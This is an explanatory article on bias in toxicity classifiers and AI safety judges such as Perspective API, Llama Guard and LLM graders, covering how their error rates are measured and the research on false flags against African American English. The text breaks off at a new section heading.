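# Biased Toxicity Classifiers and Their Effect on Language Model Safety Tests and Refusals

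## What a safety judge is and how its errors are counted

Toxicity classifiers are programs that score text for rudeness, abuse or hate. News sites and social platforms began using them in the late 2010s, when comments arrived faster than human moderators could read them. AI developers later applied the same programs to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to check whether a model writes abusive text and to clean up the text it learns from. Many classifiers flag harmless text more often when the writer writes in a minority dialect, names a minority group or repeats a slur that the group has reclaimed. Some also miss abuse aimed at those groups.

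Here, "safety judge" means any automated system that labels text as harmful or harmless. Safety judges include older classifiers and newer systems built from language models, which now do much of this work. A developer who relies on a safety judge inherits its errors. If the judge wrongly labels text in a dialect as abusive, a language model that writes in that dialect gets a worse safety score than it deserves.

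### Three kinds of judge

A toxicity classifier is trained on a large number of texts that people have labeled as toxic or not. Training adjusts the classifier until its scores match those labels. The most widely used one has been Perspective API, from Jigsaw, a technology unit of Google's parent company. (An API is an interface through which other software sends in text and gets back a result.) The people who label the texts may follow a written policy, but OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier is never given the policy text. The classifier learns the policy only indirectly, from what the flagged examples have in common. To change the policy, a developer has to retrain the classifier.

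A guard model is a language model given extra training for the single task of labelling prompts or responses as safe or unsafe under a written policy. The policy usually goes into the model's input alongside the text to be judged. Meta set the pattern with Llama Guard, a general language model fine-tuned on safety examples sorted into six categories of harm to answer "safe" or "unsafe". *Opir* (2026), which introduces a rival classifier, finds that later guard models follow the same template. Their outputs differ a good deal, however. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) audited four current moderation systems. Among them, LlamaGuard 3 gives a verdict and one of 14 hazard categories, while WildGuard gives three yes-or-no answers (is the request harmful, is the response harmful, is the response a refusal) and no category.

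The third option is to ask a general-purpose language model for a grade, using a prompt that describes the task instead of special training for moderation. This has become the normal way to score safety benchmarks, the standard tests of whether a model produces harmful output. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (Gugg, Niederländer et al., 2026) lists 23 well-known benchmarks for safety and bias. All six that date from 2024 or later use a language model as judge, some together with fixed rules. The category overlaps with that of guard models, since one of the six, HarmBench, uses a language model that its developers tuned for judging.

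Many deployments combine several kinds of judge. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still outperform its own policy-reading guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slow and expensive to run. Internally, the company therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and passes only the text they flag to a slower model that reasons from the policy. In this kind of setup, the second judge can overturn a false alarm but cannot correct a miss, because the missed text never reaches it.

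### From a score to a verdict

Most toxicity classifiers return a number between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which a text is flagged. Researchers using Perspective have generally picked a value between 0.5 and 0.7, so a comment that scores 0.6 can count as toxic in one study but not in another. Gugg and colleagues counted a text as toxic if it scored 0.5 or above on Perspective's general toxicity score. Chance and Chang used a threshold of 0.7 on its separate score for attacks on identity.

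A Perspective score of 0.7 reflects the model's confidence that a text is toxic, assuming that half of all texts are. It does not mean that the text is 70% toxic or that seven in ten readers would object to it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a data set that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real comment section. Jigsaw published guidance on thresholds, but researchers had validated those values only for particular collections of text, and many later studies chose a threshold without reporting it.

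Guard models also have thresholds, though these are easier to overlook. ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, compares the probability that its next word is "Yes" (meaning the text violates the policy) with the probability that it is "No", and the usual threshold is 0.5. OpenAI's moderation service, omni-moderation, returns a score for each category of harm, but Chance and Chang note that outsiders cannot see the threshold between acceptable and unacceptable.

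Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labels text safe, controversial or unsafe, and users choose how to treat the controversial label. Strict mode counts it as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. This choice strongly affects the results in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which are given as F1, a figure up to 100 that is high only when the judge catches most harmful texts and most of its flags are correct. On a set of prompts from OpenAI's moderation research, the largest version scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. On another set, called Aegis, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The report's headline average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each benchmark. A user has to pick one mode before knowing the correct answers, and so can expect a lower average.

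### Where the verdicts go

Around a language model, developers use these verdicts in four places.

Before training a model, developers use a judge to score the raw text they have collected, and they remove whatever it flags. The model therefore can't learn from harmless text that the judge flags by mistake.

During training, a judge's verdicts serve as labels or rewards. Researchers have trained new classifiers on Perspective scores instead of human labels. A judge can also act as a reward model, scoring a language model's responses so that training favours the higher-scoring ones. The Qwen team used Qwen3Guard this way.

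After a language model is trained, a judge grades its outputs. The standard example is RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 benchmark of about 100,000 sentence beginnings. The model completes each one, and Perspective scores the completions. In a 2023 Tech Brew interview, *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering for Perspective, said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used the tool to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data.

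Finally, a judge can block output while people are using the system. OpenAI runs its internal policy-reading model on the output of its video generator Sora 2 to stop unsafe material in real time, and one version of Qwen3Guard checks a response piece by piece as the language model writes it. A false alarm here immediately affects a user, who asked for something harmless and did not get it.

When the same judge is used in more than one of these places, its mistakes in one can make its mistakes in another look correct. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation.

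### Counting the errors

A judge can make two kinds of error, and each has its own rate. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that the judge flags. The miss rate is the share of harmful texts that it does not flag. Many papers instead report the true positive rate (TPR), which is one minus the miss rate. The FPR and the miss rate each measure errors on only one of the two groups of texts.

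Accuracy, the share of all texts that the judge labels correctly, combines both kinds of error and can hide a lot. In an invented example, a site tests a judge on 10,000 comments, 9,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. One in ten comments in each group is harmful.

| | Harmless texts | Wrongly flagged | FPR | Harmful texts | Missed | Miss rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8,100 | 405 | 5% | 900 | 180 | 20% | 93.5% |
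| Group B | 900 | 135 | 15% | 100 | 20 | 20% | 84.5% |
| All | 9,000 | 540 | 6% | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 92.6% |

The judge is 92.6% accurate overall, but it flags harmless comments from group B three times as often as harmless comments from group A. Group B supplies only a tenth of the data, so its errors have little effect on overall accuracy. Accuracy is also a weak standard here because a judge that never flagged anything would score 90% on these comments. The FPRs alone understate the consequences for moderators. Of the 215 comments from group B that the judge flags, 135 (63%) are harmless, compared with 36% for group A.

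Some studies summarise the gap as the ratio of a group's FPR to the overall FPR. For group B that is 15% divided by 6%, or 2.5; a ratio of 1 would mean that the group's FPR equals the overall FPR. The ratio is useful for comparing many groups, but it depends on each group's share of the harmless comments. If the two groups had contributed equal numbers of harmless comments, the overall FPR would have been 10% and group B's ratio only 1.5, even with each group's FPR unchanged. It is safer to report each group's FPR as well, with the counts behind it.

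All of these figures change when the threshold moves. A higher threshold lowers the FPR and usually raises the miss rate. AUC (area under the curve) describes a judge without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. For example, if three harmless texts score 0.20, 0.45 and 0.60, and two harmful ones score 0.55 and 0.80, there are six ways to pair a harmful text with a harmless one. The harmful text scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

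Every score might rise by 0.10 if the same five messages were written in a dialect that the classifier associates with abuse. The order of the texts would not change, so the AUC would still be 0.83. But at a threshold of 0.5, the judge would flag two of the three harmless texts instead of one. A judge can therefore have the same AUC within each of two groups and still treat them very differently at a shared threshold. AUC shows whether a judge can tell harmful texts from harmless ones at all, but it does not measure the FPR at the threshold in use.

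All of these measures also depend on the texts being labelled correctly. If the labellers shared the judge's bias against a dialect, the judge's false alarms on that dialect would count as correct decisions.

### Text written by a group and text about it

Much of the research on these biases concerns African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Its grammar is as regular as that of any other variety. For instance, "she be working" means that she usually works, whereas "she working" means that she is working now. Not all Black Americans speak AAE, and many who do switch between it and Standard American English (SAE), which researchers compare it with. Some papers call AAE "African American Language" and call SAE "White-aligned English" or "White Mainstream English".

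The suspicion that toxicity classifiers penalise AAE reached the general press in 2019. In *Google’s Hate Speech Detection A.I. Has a Racial Bias Problem*, Vanian (2019) reported that researchers at the University of Washington, Carnegie Mellon and the Allen Institute had found that Perspective often classed comments in the dialect as toxic. A little earlier, Jigsaw had found another failure in its own tests, where "I am a gay man" scored as toxic merely because it names an identity.

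These two findings concern different kinds of text, though people often discuss them together. The first is about text written in a group's dialect, such as "He be at work by six", which mentions no group, while the second is about text that mentions a group, even in standard English, such as "I am a gay man". A judge may handle one kind well and the other badly, and a fix for one may not help the other. Vasserman described how Jigsaw dealt with identity terms (words such as "gay" or "Muslim" that name a social group) by adding harmless sentences that contain them to the training data. There is no obvious reason those sentences would teach a classifier anything about the grammar of AAE.

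Dialect and identity terms need different tests. To test for dialect bias, the tester puts a message into another variety of English without changing its meaning. For identity terms, the tester changes only the group that a sentence names. Both are counterfactual tests, which compare scores on texts that differ in only one respect. Testers also need to check whether the judge misses abuse in text about a group, since a judge that flags "I am a gay man" may still let through veiled abuse of gay men. Reclaimed slurs have features of both cases, because the word names the group and its meaning depends on who is speaking.

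The statistics can be ambiguous in the same way. "The FPR for Black Americans" might be measured on harmless texts that Black Americans wrote or on harmless texts that mention them, and the two rates can lead to opposite conclusions about the same judge.

### Perspective API, 2017 to 2026

Google and Jigsaw launched Perspective on 23 February 2017. Google's announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, described a model that scored new comments by their similarity to comments people had found toxic. The model was trained on hundreds of thousands of comments that human reviewers had labelled. The New York Times was an early partner. Its moderators were reading about 11,000 comments a day before publication, and the paper could open only about a tenth of its articles to comments.

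In Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and also "likely to make someone leave a discussion". According to Hartmann and colleagues, the annotators who labelled the training data could mark a comment as toxic if it met either half of this definition, so rudeness alone was enough. Neither version defines hate speech, which attacks people for characteristics such as race or religion and can be polite. Researchers nevertheless used the toxicity score to measure hate speech, political incivility and the safety of language models, often without mentioning the difference.

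*It's Easy to Slip Toxic Language Past Alphabet's Toxic-Comment Detector* (2017), published in MIT Technology Review the day after the tool's launch, reported that "Jews are human" scored 72 out of 100 and "The Holocaust never happened" scored 21. "Few Muslims are a terrorist threat" scored 79, and "race war now" scored 24. With a threshold of 70, a site would have flagged the first sentence of each pair and published the second. The reporter chose these few sentences, so they don't give an error rate, but they do show false alarms and misses that both came from a model reacting to particular words more than to what the sentence meant.

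Perspective spread anyway because it was free, returned scores in about a tenth of a second, and had Google's name behind it. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Jigsaw later rebuilt it around a single multilingual model. It eventually covered 18 languages and, at its peak, handled 500 million requests a day. Once benchmarks such as RealToxicityPrompts used it, researchers who wanted to compare their results with earlier ones had little choice but to use it too.

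Hartmann and colleagues have since surveyed this literature and found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. In 83 of them, researchers use it as a baseline to compare with other classifiers. They use it to evaluate language models in 61, to measure toxicity in online discussions for social science in 50, and to filter training data in 29. The remaining 18 are critiques of the tool. So 90 papers, more than a third, use Perspective to build or test language models. The first author assigned each paper to a single type by hand, with a language model as a cross-check, and a few borderline papers could be classified differently. A more serious limitation is that a survey of publications misses what companies do internally, so the 29 papers are a poor guide to how much training text the tool has filtered.

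Comparisons of toxicity scores over time were less reliable than they looked, because Jigsaw repeatedly retrained Perspective and didn't let users stay on an old version. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version of Perspective. Around 10,000 prompts that had counted as toxic no longer did, and only 232 became toxic, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. A language model could therefore look safer than one tested in an earlier year only because Perspective had changed.

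Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. The company cited progress in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and offered users no direct help in moving to another. After that date, nobody can rerun an old evaluation or check a published score. To limit the damage, Hartmann and colleagues scored 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets between May and August 2026 and released the results, giving later researchers a fixed record of how the final version behaved.

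### What is replacing it

Platforms are moving mostly to guard models and general-purpose language models. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, a user asks whether to switch from Perspective to a general language model, and the answer is yes. Platforms also commonly move to OpenAI's moderation service, which is free like Perspective, and to open guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which anyone can download and run. Detoxify, the most used open classifier of the older type, is another option, but its developers trained it on data that Jigsaw released, and they warn in the documentation of bias against vulnerable minorities.

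Changing the judge also changes what the score means. Gugg and colleagues ran four judges over the same responses from five language models and measured how far each pair agreed, using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most pairs scored below 0.2. On the responses to RealToxicityPrompts, Perspective and another toxicity classifier reached 0.33, while Perspective and the language-model judge from HarmBench reached 0.02. Some of this disagreement is to be expected, because Perspective measures rudeness and HarmBench's judge checks for compliance with a harmful request. Polite instructions for making a poison would pass Perspective and fail HarmBench's judge. A toxicity rate from Perspective is therefore not directly comparable to a harm rate from its successor.

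The newer technology does not remove the dependence on a supplier either. OpenAI offers its moderation service under the name "omni-moderation-latest" and can change the model behind that name at any time, much as Jigsaw did. A downloaded guard model stays the same, but its judgments also depend on the written policy it is given. Hartmann and colleagues, who set out ten requirements for a proper successor, observe that people track versions of their prompts no more carefully than they tracked versions of their models. Editing a sentence of the policy in effect creates a new judge, whose error rates nobody has measured yet.

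## Testing whether a judge penalises a dialect

Researchers test for a dialect penalty by sorting natural posts by estimated dialect, writing the same message in two dialects, or collecting posts from authors who have stated their background. Most of the evidence that toxicity classifiers penalise AAE comes from the first method and dates from 2019. Evidence on the language models that now do much of this classification is newer and more limited.

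### Three test designs

In the first design, the tester collects many posts, estimates the dialect of each from its words, and compares how often the judge flags each group. The posts are real, so the result is close to what happens on a live platform. But posts in the two dialects also differ in topic, mood and amount of swearing, so a higher flag rate for AAE might reflect more abuse rather than bias. To measure false positives, the tester needs people to label the posts first, and their labels may have the same bias as the judge.

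Writing each message in both dialects keeps the content fixed, so any change in the judge's verdict comes from the wording. This only works if the translations are accurate, since a careless one can add an insult or drop a threat.

Many studies of this kind report only how often the verdict flips, which can mislead because it doesn't show which dialect the judge penalises. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 harmless messages in both dialects. It flags both versions of 40 messages, only the AAE version of 60, only the SAE version of 10, and neither version of the other 890. Its FPR is 10% on AAE and 5% on SAE, a penalty of five percentage points. The flip rate is 7%, and it would be the same if the AAE and SAE results were swapped. The tester should therefore count flips in each direction, separately for harmless and harmful messages.

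The third design needs a survey in which people state their race and share their account names. It is the only design of the three that directly shows how much the judge's errors affect a group of people. It is an imprecise test of dialect, though, because Black authors write many of their posts in SAE, and the content of the posts again differs between groups.

### The 2019 findings

Two studies published in 2019 established the problem, both using a dialect estimator that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built in 2016 from about 59 million tweets tagged with a location. They matched each location with census figures on the neighbourhood's racial make-up and worked out which words were typical of which population. The model estimates how much of a new tweet's language is typical of Black Americans and how much is typical of white Americans, without any information about who wrote it.

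Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, first examined the human labels in two widely used collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 (Davidson and others, 2017) and one of about 100,000 (Founta and others, 2018). The estimated probability that a tweet was in AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the second. Its correlation with "hate speech" in the first collection was close to zero (−0.06), so labellers were mostly treating the dialect as rude rather than hateful.

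The team then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets not used in training. The first classifier wrongly labelled 46.3% of non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of tweets in white-aligned English. The second wrongly labelled 26.0% of AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5%. Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem, because the first classifier was more accurate on AAE (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). More than three-quarters of the tweets in that collection are labelled offensive, so a classifier that leans towards that label is usually right.

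These error rates are calculated on the assumption that the human labels are correct, so Sap and colleagues also ran both classifiers on tweets that nobody had selected for abusive content. The table gives the average probability each classifier assigned to its main toxic label.

| Tweets | First classifier, "offensive" | Second classifier, "abusive" |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated AAE | 38.7% | 24.6% |
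| Estimated white-aligned English | 18.5% | 11.4% |
| Authors who said they were Black | 20.0% | 10.8% |
| Authors who said they were white | 13.5% | 7.4% |

The ratio is about 2.1 when the estimator sorts the tweets and about 1.5 when the tweets' writers state their own race. The second figure comes from a survey of 374 Black and 3,184 white participants. Nobody labelled any of these tweets for harm. The researchers stated their assumption that tweets are, on average, equally toxic across dialects.

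The finding about Perspective that reached the press is weaker than the findings about these two classifiers. In one example from Sap and colleagues, Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in AAE, a score of 95%. In the two labelled collections, Perspective's toxicity score had correlations of 0.31 and 0.45 with AAE. On 100,000 random tweets the correlation was only 0.06, and its correlation with stated Black authorship was 0.04. Correlations are small when few posts in a sample belong to the minority group, so these figures don't rule out a real gap in flag rates, but they also don't show that Perspective flagged ordinary AAE twice as often.

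In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) asked whether the problem was limited to one or two datasets. They trained a simple word-counting classifier on each of five datasets, which were the two that Sap and colleagues used, one by Waseem and Hovy, one by Waseem alone and one by Golbeck and others. They tested the classifiers on tweets from users whose tweets were on average at least 80% typical of one group's language. This gave 1.1 million tweets from the AAE group and 14.5 million from the SAE group. They repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 tweets from each group and compared the flag rates.

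| Training data | Who labelled it | Label | AAE | SAE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | The researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem, 2016 | Feminist and anti-racist activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson and others, 2017 | Crowdworkers | Hate | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| | | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck and others, 2017 | The researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
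| Founta and others, 2018 | Crowdworkers | Hate | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| | | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

The label "racism" was the exception. The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's data applied it half as often to AAE, and the one trained on Waseem's data applied it equally often to both dialects. Both classifiers applied it to at most 0.3% of tweets, probably because most of the racist examples in their training data were anti-Muslim, not anti-Black.

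All five classifiers showed a gap on at least one label, so a quirk in one research team's labelling can't explain it. However, these ratios compare flag rates, not false positive rates. If the AAE tweets did contain more abuse, some of the gap would reflect that real difference.

### How a label becomes a learned penalty

The bias begins with how tweets are collected, before anyone labels them. Abusive posts make up no more than about 3% of Twitter, so a random sample would waste most of the labellers' time. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) explains that researchers instead search for words and topics that often accompany abuse. Davidson and others (2017) searched for terms from Hatebase, a public list of hate-speech vocabulary. AAE speakers often use some of those terms in friendly conversation, so the collection contained a disproportionate amount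 of AAE. The AAE it contained was also unrepresentative, because only tweets with a listed term were included.

Crowdworkers then label the tweets. They usually see only the text, and aren't told who wrote it, what conversation it came from or what dialect it is in. A worker who doesn't speak AAE may take "his ass" for hostility when it means "him", and mark the tweet as offensive. If most of the workers assigned to the tweet do the same, its official label is "offensive".

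The classifier learns to reproduce these labels. A simple classifier gives each word a weight, adds up the weights in a tweet, and flags the tweet if the total is high enough. Training raises the weight of words that often appear in tweets labelled offensive. When Sap and colleagues trained such a model on the data from Founta and others, the words with the highest weights for "hateful" were the singular and plural of the n-word spelled with a final -a. Black speakers mostly use that form without hostility. Training can also raise the weight of a harmless word that nearly always appears with an offensive one, because the data give little evidence of which word led to the label and the classifier may spread the weight over both.

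A new, friendly tweet that contains these words then gets a high toxicity score. The usual test on held-out tweets from the same collection won't reveal the mistake, because the same kind of worker labelled those tweets in the same way.

Sap and colleagues tested the labelling step directly. They collected five ratings of each of 1,351 tweets from three separate groups of crowdworkers. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw the dialect that the estimator had assigned, and the third also saw the author's likely race. Among workers who saw only the tweet, 42.5% said that an AAE tweet could be offensive to someone. That fell to 33.1% among those who saw the dialect and 30.1% among those who saw the likely race. Workers in these two groups were also less likely to find the tweets offensive to themselves, but only the drop for race (from 26.9% to 18.0%) was statistically significant.

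Since the tweets were the same in every group, the information must have changed the ratings, but it is less clear why. Besides naming a dialect, the instructions told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and gave the n-word and the suffix "-ass" as examples. Some workers may have learned something about AAE, while others may just have followed the hint or wanted to avoid looking prejudiced. Either way, the experiment shows that the labels depend on what workers know, and it is the main reason researchers have proposed relabelling as a remedy. Even with the extra information, about three in ten workers called the tweets offensive to someone.

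Labellers' beliefs also matter, but much more for ratings of anti-Black posts than for ratings of posts in AAE. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts, of which five were anti-Black, five were in AAE and five were merely vulgar. Participants also completed a questionnaire that included a standard scale of racist beliefs. People who scored high on that scale rated the anti-Black posts as much less racist (a correlation of −0.57) and the AAE posts as slightly more racist. The correlation for the AAE posts was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. None of the beliefs measured was significantly linked to how offensive people found the AAE posts.

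A second experiment, with 571 posts and 173 raters, allowed the AAE posts to contain swear words and slurs. Conservative raters and those with more traditional values found these posts somewhat more offensive. The link between racist beliefs and offensiveness ratings was just short of statistical significance.

The team found no significant difference between white and Black raters' judgements of AAE in either experiment, although they had expected white raters to be harsher. Recruiting Black labellers may therefore do little by itself, since not all of them speak AAE and those who do can disagree about what is offensive. Recruiting politically committed labellers doesn't guarantee an unbiased classifier either, since the one trained on the activists' labels still flagged AAE tweets for sexism at twice the rate of SAE tweets.

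A small pilot in the same paper compared Perspective's scores with those of different raters. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated more strongly with the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who scored low (0.17). The difference was borderline (p = 0.056), so it doesn't prove that Perspective reflects the first group's views, but it is a reason to test for missed abuse.

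### Language models as judges

Each of the 2019 classifiers learned what counts as abuse from a single collection of about 7,000 to 100,000 labelled tweets. A modern language model has read far more text, including some AAE, and a tester can describe the policy to it in words, so it might do better. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2025) ran the largest test across dialects so far in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*. They took 380 English sentences that people had already rated for toxicity and produced versions in 60 language varieties, grouped into 10 clusters such as English, Arabic and Finnish. Five language models from 2024 or early 2025 then rated every version from 1 (neutral) to 5 (threats or severe hate).

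The consistency score is based on the difference between a model's rating of each dialect version and its rating of the standard version in the same cluster. The average size of these differences is divided by four, the largest difference possible, and subtracted from one. Across all clusters, GPT-4.1 scored 90.8%, an average difference of about 0.4 points on the five-point scale, and Qwen2.5 scored 83.1%, or about 0.7 points. For the English dialects alone, GPT-4.1 scored 88.3% and Qwen2.5 scored 84.7%.

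The models agreed much less with human raters. GPT-4.1's ratings differed from the human ones by about 1.7 points, roughly four times its typical difference between dialects, so a judge can be consistent across dialects and still rate all of them inaccurately.

Like a flip rate, the consistency score doesn't show whether ratings rose or fell. Faisal and colleagues therefore looked separately at how ratings changed between a sentence in standard English and its version in another variety, usually another language. Sentences that a model had rated as toxic in English received a lower rating about half the time, and more often in Sotho and Kurdish. For harmless sentences, GPT-4.1 raised its rating in fewer than 10% of cases, while Qwen2.5 did so in up to 59% in Sotho. The more common risk in this test was therefore under-protection, with false alarms concentrated in some models and some languages.

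Software produced nearly all of the material, and the only natural speech came from one Bengali speaker from Dhaka. A comparison of average ratings by two bilingual annotators suggested that translation into Bengali preserved the level of toxicity, but nobody ran a similar check for the English dialects. The consistency scores cover only sentences for which a model gave a valid answer in every variety. All 380 sentences met this condition for GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5, but only 61 did for Mistral Nemo and 13 for Gemma 3, so the last two models' scores are of little use. The headline figure for English pools ten dialects, so it doesn't show how any model treats AAE specifically.

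Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) reported results for AAE separately in *Who Speaks Matters*. They had Llama 3 8B rewrite 3,000 sentences in five dialects, then asked four language models whether each version was hateful. GPT-4 Turbo changed its verdict on 8.5% of the AAE versions and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 20.0%. But they changed it on 10.5% and 20.6% of the British versions, so these rates don't indicate a special penalty for AAE. The direction of the changes is more informative. When a model had first judged a sentence harmless, a rewrite in AAE or Jamaican English was more likely to change the verdict to "hateful" than a rewrite in the other dialects. The published version (2025) used a different set of models and again found that dialect changed more verdicts than a plain statement of the speaker's identity.

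Malik and colleagues also tried Llama Guard, but it returned refusals that they could not analyse. Few studies have tested guard models on AAE. The closest current audit, by Chance and Chang, covers reclaimed slurs, not dialect in general. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a review from October 2026, still cites the two 2019 studies as evidence that automated moderation penalises AAE. Anyone choosing between Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and OpenAI's moderation service will probably have to measure each one's FPR on AAE themselves.

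Research on related systems gives some reason to run this test. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports that the best-performing emotion classifiers it tested more often falsely detected anger and disgust in texts with many AAE features. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often prefer SAE to AAE. But in an experiment in *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), requests phrased in AAE drew fewer refusals than requests in SAE, so a tester can't safely assume the direction of the bias in a new system.

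### How well the findings survive the objections

**The dialect estimate is a rough proxy.** The estimator relies on words typical of Black neighbourhoods, and the classifier relies on words typical of tweets labelled abusive. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap between these words could produce part of the gap they found. Because the estimator relies on vocabulary, "estimated AAE" also leaves out a lot of AAE. The estimator could easily miss a tweet such as "He be at work by six", which has distinctive grammar but no unusual words. The estimate also identifies Black authors poorly, since its correlation with stated race was only 0.21.

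The comparison by stated race does not use the estimator, and its ratio is lower, at about 1.5 instead of 2.1. The lower figure is the safer estimate of what Black users would have experienced with these two classifiers, though it also assumes that the average tweet from each group was equally harmless. Because it includes what those users wrote in SAE, it does not isolate the penalty on AAE itself.

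**Machine-made AAE can be unnatural.** This objection applies to most of the tests on language models. Malik and colleagues, who speak the dialects, checked a sample of the rewrites and judged that the meaning had survived, but it seems to have changed in two of their published examples. In one, the original speaker wants to "shoot these kid like a good American", and the British version replaces this with "a good ol' fashioned British bashing". The model called the original hateful and the rewrite not hateful, but the rewrite had removed the shooting. In the other, the AAE version of a harmless remark about a medical procedure added an irritable comment about having no time for "no mess". In 372 of the 15,000 rewrites, the text was Llama's refusal to write one.

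A judge might also misjudge machine-made dialect just because the text looks strange. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of the filters that screen prompts for image generators, tested this by adding random typos that altered the prompts about as much as the dialect did. The typos hardly changed the filters' error rates, while dialect grammar often changed them substantially. Indian English was an exception and had almost no effect beyond that of the typos. Strangeness alone doesn't explain those larger changes, but the typo test can't show that native speakers would write the dialect versions.

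A better way to build pairs is to start from real AAE and translate it into SAE, so that any awkwardness from translation is in the SAE version. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) did this by having Gemini translate real tweets and three native speakers of AAE check the results. The study measured which dialect language models prefer, not which they flag, but its pairs would suit a test of a safety judge. The tweets come from the collection that Blodgett and colleagues sorted by neighbourhood, so the pairs share the limits of its dialect estimates. The flip rates on machine-made AAE show that language models judge reworded text inconsistently, but the size of any penalty on natural AAE will remain unknown until someone tests a judge on pairs like these.

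**Swear words may explain the gap.** Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, trained two newer classifiers on the two collections that Sap and colleagues had used, and ran them on 50,000 tweets that were very likely to be in AAE. They then took roughly 6,000 tweets containing swear words and replaced each swear word with a milder one, such as "butt" for "ass". The classifiers gave 98.6% and 95.7% of these tweets a toxic label of some kind before the change, and 66.0% and 56.5% after it.

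Removing swear words greatly reduced flagging, but the classifiers still flagged many of the rewritten tweets. Harris and colleagues checked 50 rewrites by hand and found that 78% had lost every swear word and kept their meaning. Even if the classifiers flagged all the failed rewrites, they must still have flagged about 56% and 44% of the successful ones, compared with 29% and 25% of AAE tweets overall. One classifier still labelled "Brittany dry butt" offensive and the other labelled it abusive, which is reasonable because it is an insult. The remaining flags probably come from a mixture of real rudeness, other words and dialect, but the study has no matching set of SAE tweets that could separate them. For the same reason, it shows that swear words cause many of the flags on AAE but not how much of the difference between AAE and SAE they explain.

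Davidson and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of how much two of the words contribute to the gap in flag rates. The n-word in its -a spelling appeared in 2.25% of their AAE tweets and 0.15% of their SAE tweets, and "bitch" appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%. The classifiers trained on the two crowdworker collections flagged nearly every tweet with either word, whichever group it came from. Together the two words can add at most about 3.3 percentage points to the gap, which is no more than a quarter of the total of 13.8 points for one classifier and 14.8 for the other. Sap and colleagues similarly found that leaving out all tweets with any single word barely changed most of their correlations. The one exception was the weak correlation between AAE and "hateful" in the larger collection, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they left out tweets with the n-word.

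Harris and colleagues found that grammar had little effect. They searched for phrases typical of AAE, such as "finna" (about to), "he be" and "ain't nobody", and sorted the matching tweets into four grammatical categories. The first classifier called between 25% and 29% of the tweets in each category offensive, compared with 28% of all the AAE tweets. But this compares AAE with other AAE, and tweets without a listed phrase may still contain plenty of AAE grammar. One of the four categories also had only 138 tweets. The result shows that those phrases don't raise the score further, but not whether an SAE version of the same tweets would score lower.

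Newer systems may also respond to grammar more than these classifiers did. *Not Safe for All* found its large shifts with dialect grammar, and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that sentence structure was the strongest trigger of the preference for SAE in the six language models it tested.

Whether swearing justifies the gap depends on the policy. If a children's site bans all profanity, flagging "I saw his ass yesterday" is correct, and AAE speakers lose more posts because the rule itself affects them more. If the policy bans only abuse or hate, the same flag is a false positive. A tester can separate the two problems with two sets of harmless pairs, one with no swear words in either version and one in which the AAE version keeps its usual vocabulary. A gap in the first set suggests that the judge is reacting to grammar, spelling or other dialect words, while a gap only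 in the second suggests that the cause is how it treats profanity, which needs a different fix.

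## Testing whether naming a group raises the score

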